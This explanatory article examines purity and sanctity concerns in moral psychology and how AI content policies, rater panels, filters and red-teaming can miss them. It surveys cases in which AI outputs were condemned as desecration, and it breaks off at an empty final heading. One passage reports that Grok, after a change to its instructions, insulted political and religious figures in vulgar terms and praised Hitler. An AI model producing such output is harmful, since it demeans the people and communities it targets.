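# Purity and sanctity violations in AI content policy

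## What are purity and sanctity concerns, and how does an AI content policy work?

A purity concern is a judgement that an act is wrong because it defiles, degrades or desecrates. For example, a user might ask an AI image generator for a picture of a revered saint kneeling in sewage and keep the result on a laptop. The user doesn't taunt any believers with the picture and nobody is injured, but it still strikes many people as gravely wrong. When the thing defiled is sacred, as it is here, the judgement is usually called a sanctity concern.

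An AI content policy is a set of rules on what a system may produce and what people may use it for. Companies sort outputs mostly by harm, unfairness and illegality, and a picture of a saint in sewage doesn't fit easily into any of those categories. To see where a policy might miss such a picture, readers need some moral psychology and some knowledge of how engineers turn a written rule into a working system.

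### The three ethics

The anthropologist Richard Shweder studied how Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar explained their moral judgements. From their explanations, he proposed that people talk about right and wrong in three moral languages: the ethics of autonomy, community and divinity. *The CAD Triad Hypothesis* (Rozin, Lowery and colleagues, 1999) gives a short definition of each, with everyday cases.

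In the ethic of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences and rights, and an act is wrong because it hurts someone or infringes on their freedom, as when someone steals a purse from a blind person. In the ethic of community, a person holds a role in a family, a workplace or a nation, and an act is wrong because it fails in duty, loyalty or respect, as when a son stays away from his mother's funeral. In the ethic of divinity, a person is a creature with a bit of God within, and an act is wrong because it disrespects the sacredness of God or brings impurity and degradation on oneself or others. Rozin and colleagues' examples include touching a corpse and eating rotten meat.

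According to *The Cultural Development Of Three Fundamental Moral Ethics* (Jensen, 2011), all three ethics may have universal roots, though communities rank them differently. They classify people's reasons more than their acts. Rozin and colleagues point out that if the dead have rights and feelings, touching a corpse or missing the funeral can harm the dead person, which makes the complaint one about autonomy. A believer who thinks the saint in heaven suffers from the picture is also making an autonomy complaint. Psychologists still dispute whether purity is one thing, or whether people who condemn impurity are perceiving some kind of harm.

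### Moral foundations theory and its questionnaire

*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) traces the history of the narrower view of morality that Shweder was arguing against. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology, held that virtue comes down to justice. Carol Gilligan added care. Elliot Turiel then limited morality to justice, rights and welfare, and labelled other rules, such as local ones on how to worship, "social conventions". Shweder replied that this tradition had studied only the concerns that secular Western societies develop most fully.

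Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who had worked with Shweder, and Craig Joseph looked for concerns that recur in moral codes around the world and already have an evolutionary explanation. They compared these concerns to taste. Cuisines differ enormously, but they all have to appeal to the same five kinds of taste receptor. Their list of moral "receptors", published in 2004, also had five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which other versions of the theory call purity. Haidt later suggested liberty as a sixth. He writes on his home page that the theory "owes a great deal" to Shweder. Care and fairness roughly correspond to Shweder's category of autonomy, loyalty and authority to community, and sanctity to divinity.

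In this theory, a foundation is a readiness to learn certain values. Graham and colleagues compare it to the first draft of a book, which a particular culture then edits. People may therefore share a disposition to hold things sacred and still disagree completely about what is sacred.

Researchers now measure how strongly a person holds each concern with the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-2). Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed it in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), using data from 25 populations. They split fairness into two scales, equality and proportionality, because a person can care about reducing inequality and also about rewarding merit. The questionnaire has 36 statements, six for each scale. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and the score for each scale is the average of its six answers.

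| Scale | Intuitions it measures | One of its statements, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding emotional and physical damage to another person | We should all care for people in emotional pain |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | The world would be better if everyone earned the same |
| Proportionality | Reward according to merit or contribution | Harder workers should end up with more money |
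| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group, competing with others | Children should learn loyalty to their country |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authorities, defence of traditions | Obedience to parents is an important virtue |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination and degradation | The body is a temple with something sacred inside |

The other five purity statements deal with chastity, foul language, unease about an acquaintance's harmless sexual fetish, a preference for natural medicines, and virginity until marriage. No statement mentions a defiled image, book or shrine. A purity score therefore only indirectly measures how someone would react to the picture of the saint in sewage, because a person could be indifferent to every statement about sex and medicine and still recoil from the picture.

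### Dislike, etiquette and insult

Some people who object to the saint picture simply dislike it. In his doctoral dissertation, Haidt presented people with stories about offensive acts that had no victim, such as eating one's dead pet dog, and examined whether they judged the act a moral violation, a breach of social convention or a matter of personal preference. Someone who merely dislikes the picture treats it as a matter of personal preference. They would not hang it on their own wall but have no complaint against a stranger who does, whereas someone with a purity concern thinks the stranger is wrong to hang it.

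Etiquette applies to more people than a preference does, but only where the custom holds. A guest who keeps their shoes on in a house where everyone takes them off breaks a rule, but the act would be fine if the hosts dropped the rule. By contrast, a believer who condemns the picture usually doesn't think a change in local custom would make it acceptable. The line between etiquette and morality depends on who is judging. A tourist may see wearing shoes in a temple as bad manners, while a worshipper may see it as defilement. Rozin and colleagues classed a teenager starting dinner before everyone else has food as a breach of the ethic of community, though the act fits more naturally under convention in Turiel's scheme.

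The distinction between insult and defilement matters most for AI policy, because policies already have rules about insult. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) collects the category definitions of 17 safety taxonomies and child-safety benchmarks. The hate category of Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, covers responses that demean or dehumanise people on the basis of sensitive personal characteristics. Such a rule protects people, so it might well apply if somebody pinned the saint picture to a church door to humiliate the congregation. While the picture stays on a laptop, there is nobody for the rule to protect, but a believer who objects to the defilement itself has the same objection in both cases.

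### From written policy to working filter

Developers put a content policy into practice in stages, and a concern can drop out at four points along the way.

The first step is to write a safety taxonomy, the list of categories used to decide which content a developer, filter or benchmark treats as unsafe. In Egal and Taskin's collection, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has four categories, while KORA, a child-safety benchmark, has 26. Few developers write their list from scratch. The image-safety project *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) adapted a taxonomy that already merged the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic with earlier research lists. Its version has 15 harm categories and 55 subcategories. The researchers use the subcategories to decide which images to look for, and the 15 parent categories to label them. In a scheme built this way, nobody searches for examples of a concern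 that has no category, and any example that turns up by chance has no label of its own.

*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), which describes a small filter, argues that verdicts under a home-made taxonomy are not comparable across systems. The filter's categories therefore group the 12 hazards of a public standard, MLCommons AILuminate. But developers who adopt a standard unchanged also adopt its omissions. They can depart from the standard, and this filter adds two categories to it. *SingGuard* (2026), a filter for text and images, lets operators adapt its default policy to regional constraints. Such changes fix an omission only if someone thinks of the missing rule and writes it down.

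Next, a developer or researcher pays people, called raters, to judge whether example content is offensive, harmful or against policy. In *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), each rater marked 40 social media comments on a five-point scale from not offensive at all to extremely offensive, with five obviously harmless comments mixed in to catch careless answers. Half the raters also received a definition of extreme offensiveness, which referred to hurtful words meant to insult "a targeted individual or group". A rater who followed that definition literally would have no grounds for giving the top score to a comment that defiles a scripture but isn't aimed at any person or group.

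Even without such a definition, a purity concern shows up in the labels only if a rater holds it. For D3CODE, Davani and colleagues recruited raters across 21 countries, though only people who reported a high level of English, and kept each rater's answer separate because they wanted to study disagreement. A developer who needs one label per example has to merge the answers, commonly by majority. Suppose one person in ten holds a concern, and a comment is objectionable on no other ground. With three raters picked at random, the chance that none holds the concern is about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the chance that at least two do, enough for a majority, is about 3%. D3CODE gathered at least 24 labels for each comment. A panel of that size would include someone who holds the concern 92% of the time, but people who hold it would almost never be a majority. Recruiting more raters therefore helps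 only if the developer also changes how it combines their answers.

Some developers now generate most of their training examples by machine. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter trained on prompts that language models produced from a written "constitution" of 46 policies, 29 on harmful content and 17 on harmless content, with 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, the pipeline also creates a harmless counterpart that keeps the topic and vocabulary but changes the intent or framing, so that the filter learns more than a list of alarming words. With this method, the training data doesn't depend on who happened to be on a rating panel. The data also follows the written policy more closely, since there is no rater who might object to something the policy's writers never considered.

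Developers then use the labelled examples to train a moderation filter, a model that scores prompts or outputs against the taxonomy and flags or blocks violations. The small filter in the *Distillation Recipe* gives seven scores, one per category, each between 0 and 1. It prints "safe" if every score is below its category's threshold, which is 0.5 unless the operator changes it. "Safe" therefore means only that the filter flagged none of the seven categories, and lowering the thresholds doesn't make it check for anything else. An image filter of this design might still block a desecrating picture that was also pornographic, but only because of the sexual content.

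Developers can also train the main model to decline certain requests, and such a model may well refuse to draw the saint in sewage even though no category mentions it. Egal and Taskin call this kind of behaviour improvisation. They found no category for children who mention abuse to a chatbot, and they argue that nothing in the system then measures or guarantees the response. Similarly, a model that refuses a request today for reasons nobody wrote down may comply after the next round of training, and no test would detect the change.

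In red-teaming, people or other models deliberately try to make a system produce unacceptable output so that its developers can find and fix the failures. HaloGuard's developers do this continuously and use the results to strengthen the filter. If no test prompt asks for a desecrated object, the system's behaviour on such requests stays unknown. The taxonomy strongly influences this stage too, because HaloGuard's developers count coverage by subcategory, and the count doesn't show when a prompt that fits no subcategory is missing. Red-teaming is still the stage most likely to reveal a missing category, provided that testers may report an output as unacceptable when no rule forbids it.

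A policy can also lose a concern at the last stage, the response. According to Egal and Taskin, every classifier in their audit produces a flag that is used to block, filter or refuse. When a child reports abuse, suppressing the message makes matters worse. Sacred things raise a different difficulty. What one person sees as desecration, another may see as satire, art history or honest unbelief, so a policy writer who can only block may reasonably prefer to have no category at all. Filters can support other responses. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists logging, routing and escalation among the uses of a filter's verdict, and mentions another filter, Qwen3Guard, that has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe. But detecting a concern does little for the person who holds it unless the policy permits some response between silence and refusal.

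### Two claims

Critics who think AI policy neglects the sacred make two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that safety taxonomies omit purity and sanctity concerns. Anyone can check this against the published definitions, though raters and models may act on a concern that no definition names. The second is that the omission is a fault. An audit of every taxonomy would not establish this, because a developer may have left the category out on purpose and been right to do so. A survey in which most of the world condemned the saint picture would not establish it either. Graham and colleagues call their own project "descriptive, not normative", meaning that they record what people condemn without deciding whether anyone else should act on it.

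## Which AI outputs have people condemned as desecration?

Since 2025, religious bodies, families, prosecutors and voters have condemned AI-generated pictures, videos and text as disrespectful or sacrilegious. Their statements usually mix three complaints: that the output wronged a particular person, that it insulted a group, and that it defiled something sacred. Only the last concerns purity or sanctity. A rough test is whether the objector would still condemn the output if the person had consented and the maker felt no contempt for the group. If so, the complaint is about defilement.

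### Gurus, gods and a temple floor

A Sikh objection to a YouTube video comes closest to a complaint about defilement alone. In May 2025 Dhruv Rathee, a popular Indian YouTuber, used AI-generated animation to tell the story of Guru Gobind Singh, the tenth Sikh guru. According to The Week's *In soup for AI visuals of Sikh gurus Dhruv Rathee takes down* (2025), three Sikh organisations demanded that he remove the video at once and that the government take the strictest possible action. They were the Akal Takht, the highest seat of Sikh religious authority; the SGPC, which manages Sikh shrines; and the Shiromani Akali Dal, a political party. Rathee took the video down and wrote that many viewers had liked it, but some felt strongly that "any animated depiction of the Sikh Gurus conflicts with their beliefs".

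Rathee had presented the guru as a hero, so the complaint didn't depend on any contempt in the video but on a rule older than image generators. According to ThePrint's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee takes down video after backlash over AI depiction*, the SGPC passed a resolution in 2003 against actors playing the gurus, and a sub-committee extended it to animation in 2019. A more accurate or more flattering animation would have broken the rule just as badly. Removing the video answered the complaint about defilement, but Rathee said he was trying to avoid a political or religious controversy, which doesn't amount to accepting the rule.

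Hindu devotees of Lord Jagannath have no such rule against pictures, and prints and carvings of the god are common throughout the Indian state of Odisha. But in January 2026 the administrators of his temple in Puri went to the police about a social media account that had posted AI-generated photos and videos of him. They called the material "unacceptable" and "objectionable", according to Editorji's *AI videos of Lord Jagannath surface, police complaint filed* (2026). A researcher on Jagannath culture told Deccan Herald that the depiction had "no basis in temple tradition". The objection is partly about authority, because the temple decides how people may show and serve the god, and someone outside the temple had ignored that authority. In Shweder's terms, the complaint comes from the ethic of community as well as the ethic of divinity.

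Two months later, an AI-generated image circulated of a turbaned skeleton wearing shoes inside the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest Sikh shrine, where visitors take off their shoes. No real shoe had touched the floor, so a policy writer would have to decide whether a picture of defilement counts as defilement too. PTC News' *Sri Akal Takht Sahib acting Jathedar raises concern over misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the acting head of the Akal Takht asked Sikhs not to share such content. He used the language of insult, describing the content as "targeting" Sikh institutions and gurus.

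### Invented scripture

Chatbots have drawn a different objection, that they misquote holy texts. In July 2025 the SGPC emailed the operators of more than a dozen AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Midjourney. *SGPC Raises Objection To AI-Generated Misinformation On Sikhism* (Moudgil, 2025) quotes the SGPC's president, Harjinder Singh Dhami, as saying that some applications present distorted versions of Gurbani, the Sikh sacred verses, and that this "amounts to disrespect and sacrilege". Alongside this charge of defilement, Dhami complained of insult and harm to individual learners. He said that altered images of the gurus had hurt the community's feelings, and that young people who learn about their heritage from AI were being misled.

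The SGPC asked the companies to correct the errors and asked India's home minister for a policy. An AI company would want to correct errors anyway, and it can do so without taking a view on whether the verses are holy. The scripture complaint is therefore probably the easiest of these cases for a developer to act on.

Making an AI's answers accurate might not end the objections, however. An app called "Sikh GPT" offered answers "based on the wisdom of Sri Guru Granth Sahib Ji", the Sikh scripture. Sikhs regard that scripture as their living guru, so the app came close to taking on a sacred role. Asia Samachar's *Sikh GPT in early testing phase, says promoter* reports that its answers included fabricated verses and real material taken out of context, and that a British Sikh charity asked the Akal Takht to intervene. The SGPC then formed an eight-member committee on AI. One member objected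 in The Tribune that these systems work by approximation and probability, methods that have "no standing" with revealed scripture. The member also wanted verified Sikh sources and direct talks with OpenAI, Meta and Google, which suggests that better data would meet at least part of the complaint. A stricter believer could still object to a machine composing guidance in the guru's name, even when every verse is right.

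### Martin Luther King Jr. and the consent of an estate

In October 2025, users of Sora 2, OpenAI's video app, made clips of the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. Some showed him using racist language, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025) describes one in which he swears during a famous speech. His daughter Bernice King complained (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*), and his estate asked OpenAI to act. The company then stopped the app from depicting him.

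All three complaints could apply here. The videos wronged King, if the dead can be wronged, and they certainly affected his daughter. They insulted Black Americans by putting racist words in his mouth. Many Americans also treat King and his speeches with something near reverence, and might feel that the clips defiled both. OpenAI and the estate used the word "disrespectful" in their joint statement, which fits any of the three complaints, so this case is weak evidence of a sanctity concern.

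According to Bloomberg, OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but held that the person shown, or that person's relatives, should have the final say over the likeness. This position addressed the complaint that a person was wronged. Under that principle, a family could approve a video that millions found degrading, or refuse one that everyone else found moving.

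The remedy also requires someone entitled to request it. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* reports that representatives of other historical figures may ask for the same treatment. King, who died in 1968, has an estate. The SGPC would speak for Guru Gobind Singh, who died in 1708, but it does not own his likeness as an estate would, and a god has no heirs. If consent is the only rule available, the figures people hold most sacred may get the least protection.

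### A president as Jesus and as pope

On 12 April 2026, Donald Trump posted an apparently AI-generated picture of himself in a white robe and red cloak. He held a glowing orb in one hand and rested the other on the forehead of a sick man, whose head shone with light. Conservative Christians who normally support him were among the first to object. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump post appearing to depict him as Jesus removed amid backlash* (2026) quotes the Protestant writer Megan Basham, who called it "OUTRAGEOUS blasphemy" and told Trump to ask forgiveness "from the American people and then from God".

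Basham named a nation and God as the injured parties. Michael Knowles, a Catholic podcaster, urged Trump to delete the picture "no matter the intent", so his objection did not depend on whether Trump meant contempt. Nobody seems to have argued that the picture wronged any person other than, arguably, Jesus.

An unnamed official in Trump's administration said that people at Trump's rallies already depict him as a kind of messiah, but that "when you do it yourself" it is "sacrilegious at best". The official objected partly to who posted the image, which a filter that scores only the picture can't take into account.

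The post disappeared from Trump's account after more than twelve hours. Trump told reporters he had thought it showed him "as a doctor" and had to do with the Red Cross. He denied the likeness and didn't answer the complaints, although removing the post gave the objectors what they had asked for. His critics also had mixed motives. *Trump refuses to apologize to the Pope* (Weissert, Boak and Winfield, 2026) reports that Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, attacked the "desecration of Jesus" while his country was at war with the United States. Muslims honour Jesus as a prophet, so Pezeshkian may have been sincere, but the accusation was also useful to him.

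Trump had offended some Christians in a similar way a year earlier. He shared a fake image of himself as pope weeks after Pope Francis died, and Cardinal Timothy Dolan, usually friendly to him, condemned it, according to Axios' *Poll* (2026). The sacred thing was the papal office, which was vacant. The image therefore didn't impersonate a living pope, but Catholics in mourning could still take it as an insult.

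### When the charge protects the powerful

Turkey's action against Grok, the chatbot that answers users publicly on the social network X, shows how easily a government can include itself among the things that deserve reverence. In July 2025 Grok's developer, xAI, changed its instructions to permit politically incorrect content as long as arguments supported it. When Turkish users then asked about political and religious figures, Grok insulted those figures in vulgar terms. Its targets included President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his mother and the Prophet Muhammad, according to NUNS's *Turkish Court Orders Block on X's Grok for Insulting Leaders*.

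The Ankara prosecutor's office opened a case over Grok's statements about "Atatürk, our President, and our Prophet", as translated by the Turkish news site Bianet. That wording does not distinguish between Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder, whom many Turks revere as a national symbol; a living politician who could say he was personally wronged; and a prophet whom Muslims hold sacred. The prosecutor also acted on the office's own initiative (*ex officio*), so the case is poor evidence of what ordinary Turkish believers thought of the posts.

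A Turkish court blocked about 50 of the Grok posts on 9 July. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reports that the court cited national security and public order. X removed some posts and hid others from users in Turkey. xAI said that it had "taken action to ban hate speech", a statement that also covered Grok's praise of Hitler that week. The court was concerned with public order and xAI with insults to groups, and neither addressed defilement as such.

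Critics say Turkey often uses its insult law to stifle dissent, while the government says the law protects the dignity of the president's office, according to a Reuters report carried as The Star's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Turkish courts' other orders against Grok support the critics' view. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026) lists four further cases between February 2025 and August 2026. None of the blocked posts concerned religion; they were about a deputy minister's relative who allegedly got a civil service job without the required exam, stock market manipulation, an academic appointment and fake diplomas.

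Batuhan Mumcu, a deputy culture minister, figures in both kinds of case. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that in July 2025 he accused Spotify of targeting "religious and national values". That December, a court blocked three Grok posts about stock manipulation allegations involving him. The religious charge in July had a real basis, since Grok's abuse of the Prophet would have offended many people. But it also gave a widely acceptable reason for a power that courts had already used in February to hide an allegation of favouritism.

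In India, individuals have faced the accusation. In October 2025, police in Uttar Pradesh arrested a villager over an AI-generated video of a fight between the god Ram and B. R. Ambedkar, the main architect of India's constitution and a fierce critic of caste. The Free Press Journal reports that a local official of the BJP, India's ruling party, filed the complaint, and that objectors said the video hurt the sentiments of Ram's devotees. The police thus acted on an insult to a group. Ambedkar also has devoted followers, who might well have had their own objection to the video.

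A 2026 dispute in Punjab was about whether a video was real or made with AI. The Akal Takht accused the state's chief minister, Bhagwant Mann, of sprinkling liquor on a picture of the ten Sikh gurus in the video. According to The Wire, the Akal Takht said two laboratories had examined it and found no sign of AI manipulation. If someone did generate the video with AI, Mann is the person wronged, and whoever made it used a charge of sacrilege to attack him before an election.

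### Loud complaints and common ones

The Trump picture is the only case here with a proper opinion poll. Ipsos (2026) asked about half of a sample of 2,560 American adults for their reaction to his "posting an image appearing to depict himself as Jesus". Of everyone asked, 87% reacted negatively (69% strongly) and 9% positively. Axios reports that even among people who voted for him in 2024, 80% reacted negatively. Another post, in which Trump threatened that "a whole civilization will die tonight", got a negative reaction from 76%.

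The pollsters asked people how they reacted but not why, so the 87% figure doesn't measure how many Americans condemned desecration. ABC News' *Americans have favorable view of Pope Leo* (2026) reports that 75% of people with no religion were strongly negative, compared with 68% of Protestants. Error margins are wider for such subgroups, so the gap may mean little, but strong disapproval clearly didn't require a belief that Jesus is holy. Some respondents probably saw blasphemy, and others vanity or bad taste.

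No comparable figure exists for the remaining cases. They became public because a temple administration, an estate, a prosecutor or a body like the SGPC had enough standing for newspapers to report its complaint. A small faith without a spokesman may have had the same experience without any coverage, while a few determined officials can make a rare objection look like a national one. These cases therefore don't establish how many people share the concern.

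## How much do cultures differ over purity and the sacred?

To learn how common a purity concern is, researchers have to ask people who have never complained about it. Anthropologists and psychologists have done this since the 1980s and have found wide differences between countries and equally wide ones between social classes in a single city.

### Rules for mourners and widows

*Culture and moral development* (Shweder, 2012), the online edition of a 1990 chapter, compares Bhubaneswar, an orthodox Hindu temple town, with Chicago. Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller interviewed children aged five to thirteen and adults. Those in Bhubaneswar came from Brahman (priestly caste) and "Untouchable" families, and those in Chicago came from Jewish and Christian families in Hyde Park, a secular university neighbourhood.

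The researchers presented 39 cases to both groups. Some involved breaking rules particular to India, such as a widow eating fish or an eldest son getting his hair cut the day after his father's death. Others made sense in both cities, such as someone ignoring an accident victim or a father breaking a promise to his son. The interviewers asked how serious each breach was, whether people could rightly change the rule, and whether the act would be wrong elsewhere.

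Hyde Park residents and Brahmans in Bhubaneswar both condemned unjustified violence, but they disagreed about a son who eats chicken soon after his father's death. The Hyde Park residents saw nothing wrong with it, while the Brahmans condemned it. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) recount in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* that the Brahmans spoke of polluting the soul and defiling the body. People in Bhubaneswar rated many breaches of this kind as more serious than acts that Western psychologists would call plainly immoral.

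Low-caste families in Bhubaneswar, like priestly ones, treated the town's rules on food, clothing and sex roles as obligations that bind everyone everywhere, whereas Americans judged some of those practices to be conventions. Shweder and his colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar made little or no use of the idea of a social convention.

### Turiel's objection

Turiel, whose view of morality Shweder was attacking, replied with Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig in 1987. They argued that the Americans and the people in Bhubaneswar had judged different acts. To an American, the rule that a widow may not eat fish seems an arbitrary one about diet. People in Bhubaneswar believe that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, and that a widow who eats it will act on that appetite and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans also think it wrong to hurt one's spouse, so the two groups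 may share a moral concern about harm and disagree only about what fish does and whether the dead can be hurt.

The same reasoning applies to the chicken. People in Bhubaneswar believed that the son's meal could stop his father's soul from reaching the afterlife. Anyone in Chicago who came to believe this would presumably condemn the meal too, without adopting a new kind of morality.

Turiel and his colleagues also objected to the method. Their own studies had repeatedly found that North Americans class many rules as conventions, yet Shweder's American respondents seldom did. The questions may have discouraged that answer in both cities. If so, the way the interviews were conducted partly explains the absence of conventions in the Bhubaneswar results.

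If Turiel is right, Shweder's cases don't prove that Hindus have a morality of purity separate from harm, but they still show that people in the two cities disagree about which acts are wrong. Policy writers have to deal with that disagreement whatever its source, and they can't settle whether eating a meal can keep a soul from salvation.

### Class as well as country

To test Turiel's explanation, researchers needed acts that people would condemn even while agreeing that nobody was hurt. Haidt, Koller and Dias wrote five stories about such acts for *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993). A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. A son breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave every week. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. A man has sex with a supermarket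 chicken, then cooks and eats it.

The researchers interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the wealthy south and Recife in the poorer north-east. In each city they chose 30 adults and 30 children of high social class, and 30 adults and 30 children of low social class. The better-off adults were university students. The poorer adults included night-school pupils in Recife, maids and gardeners in Porto Alegre, and passers-by outside a McDonald's in a poor part of Philadelphia.

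After each story, the interviewer asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the respondent, and whether someone should stop or punish the person. The interviewer also described two countries, one where people often do this and one where they never do, and asked whether both customs were acceptable. Anyone who called one custom bad was treating the act as wrong everywhere, which is usually the mark of a moral judgement.

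| Adults | Stop or punish, average of five stories | Wrong everywhere, average of five stories | Wrong everywhere, flag story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low class | 63% | 70% | 50% |
| Recife, students | 35% | 26% | 24% |
| Porto Alegre, low class | 57% | 64% | 67% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 34% | 29% | 13% |
| Philadelphia, low class | 63% | 63% | 50% |
| Philadelphia, students | 19% | 14% | 3% |

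Among adults, class mattered far more than country. Poorer people in Philadelphia and Recife were only seven percentage points apart on whether the acts were wrong everywhere, but poorer Philadelphians and students at a nearby university were 49 points apart. Students in Recife answered more like students in Philadelphia than like poorer people in their own city. A company that hires only graduates to rate content in Brazil could miss much of what Brazilians condemn.

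Class overlapped with race and religion in Philadelphia. All the poorer respondents there were Black and most were Baptist. The better-off respondents were White, and the students among them were evenly divided among Jews, Protestants and Catholics. But in Porto Alegre all the respondents were White and almost all were Catholic, and the gap between the classes was still 35 points. Race and denomination can't explain that gap, though schooling might.

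Country mattered more among the children. In Recife, children from well-off families said the acts were wrong everywhere 82% of the time, compared with 25% in Philadelphia.

The results count against much of Turiel's objection. Adults named a victim other than the person acting in only 13% of cases, and perceptions of harm didn't differ significantly by city or class. Haidt and colleagues then kept only the answers in which a respondent had said that the act hurt nobody and that it would bother them. The class gap remained. Poorer adults in Recife called these acts wrong everywhere 76% of the time, compared with 10% for students in Philadelphia. Americans in the study also separated morality from convention, as Turiel had found, so the interview hadn't pushed them away from making that distinction.

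The students in Philadelphia said that witnessing the acts would bother them in 65% of cases, yet they rarely thought that this made the acts wrong. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, being bothered predicted whether people judged an act universally wrong better than perceived harm did, while perceived harm was the better predictor in the permissive groups. A defender of Turiel can still reply that people sense a harm they deny when asked, which is roughly what the theory of dyadic morality holds.

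Only the flag story resembles the desecration of a revered object, and a flag is a national symbol rather than a religious one. The story also bothered people less than the ones about food and sex. Forty percent of adults said seeing it would bother them, compared with 79% for the story about the man and his chicken.

### Purity scores in 19 countries

Three cities are too few to show how concern for purity varies around the world. In May 2021, Atari and colleagues gave their questionnaire, the MFQ-2, to 3,902 people in 19 countries, about 205 in each. They balanced the samples by age, gender and political orientation, and translated the statements into local languages. The table shows purity scores for nine of the countries, with care scores for comparison. The standard deviation measures how much individuals in a country typically differ from its average.

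| Country | Largest religious group in sample | Purity, average (standard deviation) | Care, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Christian, 66% | 2.51 (0.93) | 4.01 |
| New Zealand | No religion, 47% | 2.58 (0.98) | 3.84 |
| Japan | No religion, 47% | 2.63 (0.69) | 3.03 |
| Mexico | Christian, 53% | 2.81 (0.81) | 3.77 |
| Russia | Christian, 63% | 3.25 (0.80) | 3.96 |
| South Africa | Christian, 81% | 3.40 (0.94) | 4.21 |
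| Nigeria | Christian, 77% | 3.80 (0.77) | 4.32 |
| Saudi Arabia | Muslim, 96% | 3.98 (0.72) | 4.24 |
| Egypt | Muslim, 94% | 4.19 (0.63) | 4.38 |

On a scale that spans four points, Ireland and Egypt differ by 1.68 points on purity but by 0.37 on care. Purity scores also correlated most strongly with a country's cultural distance from the United States, at 0.43, compared with 0.25 for loyalty and no more than 0.18 for any other scale. The index of cultural distance was available for 14 of the countries.

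Comparing purity scores across countries requires more caution than comparing scores for the other five concerns, because only the purity scale failed a test of whether people who hold a concern equally strongly give the same answers in different countries. Atari and colleagues accept differences in up to 25% of the values that describe how people typically answer each statement. For purity, the figure was 39.5%. Answers to the statement about the body as a temple were the least consistent, and Argentina and Chile accounted for much of the problem. Small gaps, such as the one between Ireland and New Zealand, are therefore not evidence of a real difference. The gap between Ireland and Egypt is probably too large for this problem to explain.

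Two countries with nearly the same purity score can rank purity very differently among their values. Japanese respondents had the lowest average on every scale except purity, which may partly reflect a reluctance to choose high numbers. Relative to their other answers, they don't look indifferent to purity, which they scored about level with loyalty (2.66) and authority (2.67). Irish respondents scored purity well below everything else.

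Japan also scored low on loyalty and authority, which conflicts with the common view that the community ethic is characteristic of East Asia. Loyalty was highest in Egypt (4.42), and authority was highest in Nigeria (4.21) and Egypt (4.18), so the countries that scored high on purity tended to value community too.

In early drafts of the questionnaire, the differences between cultures depended on which aspect of purity was measured. In a trial with 971 people, Atari and colleagues found that Iranians were more upset by foul language than Americans were (3.70 against 2.20) but less keen on natural medicines (2.02 against 2.46). Indians scored higher than Americans on chastity (3.65 against 2.31), but the two groups were close on a statement about being bothered by people who think nothing is sacred (3.33 and 3.17). That statement, the nearest to the concerns in the AI disputes, isn't in the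 final questionnaire.

### Religion and politics

Purity scores are more closely related to religion than scores on any other scale. Muslims averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. Religious affiliation accounted for about 46% of the variation in purity scores, compared with 24% for loyalty scores and 8% for care scores. Atari and colleagues conclude that moral values differ more by religion than by nation.

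The samples don't support that conclusion very well. More than four-fifths of the Muslims lived in Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so it is hard to separate Islam from life in an Arab country. Christians, who were spread more widely, varied a good deal. Ireland and Nigeria both have Christian majorities, and both samples answered in English, but the average purity score was 2.51 in Ireland and 3.80 in Nigeria. The 19 countries didn't include India, and only 14 respondents were Hindu, too few to analyse.

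Purity had a weaker link to politics. With the other five scales held constant, a one-point higher purity score was associated with a position only 0.13 points further right on a ten-point political scale, compared with 0.55 points for authority. The researchers plotted the relationship for each country but gave a numerical estimate only for all the countries combined.

Purity clusters with different moral concerns in different countries. In the United States, people's scores form two clusters, one of care and equality and the other of purity, loyalty, authority and proportionality. Ireland and New Zealand show a similar pattern. In Peru, purity clusters with equality. In the other 16 countries, all six concerns form a single cluster, so most of the countries don't share the American split between purity and care.

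All these figures come from people whom the researchers, quoted in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024), described as "educated enough to complete the surveys online". Class mattered a great deal in Brazil and Philadelphia, so the survey may well understate purity concerns in countries where many adults have little schooling.

### Congregations and age groups

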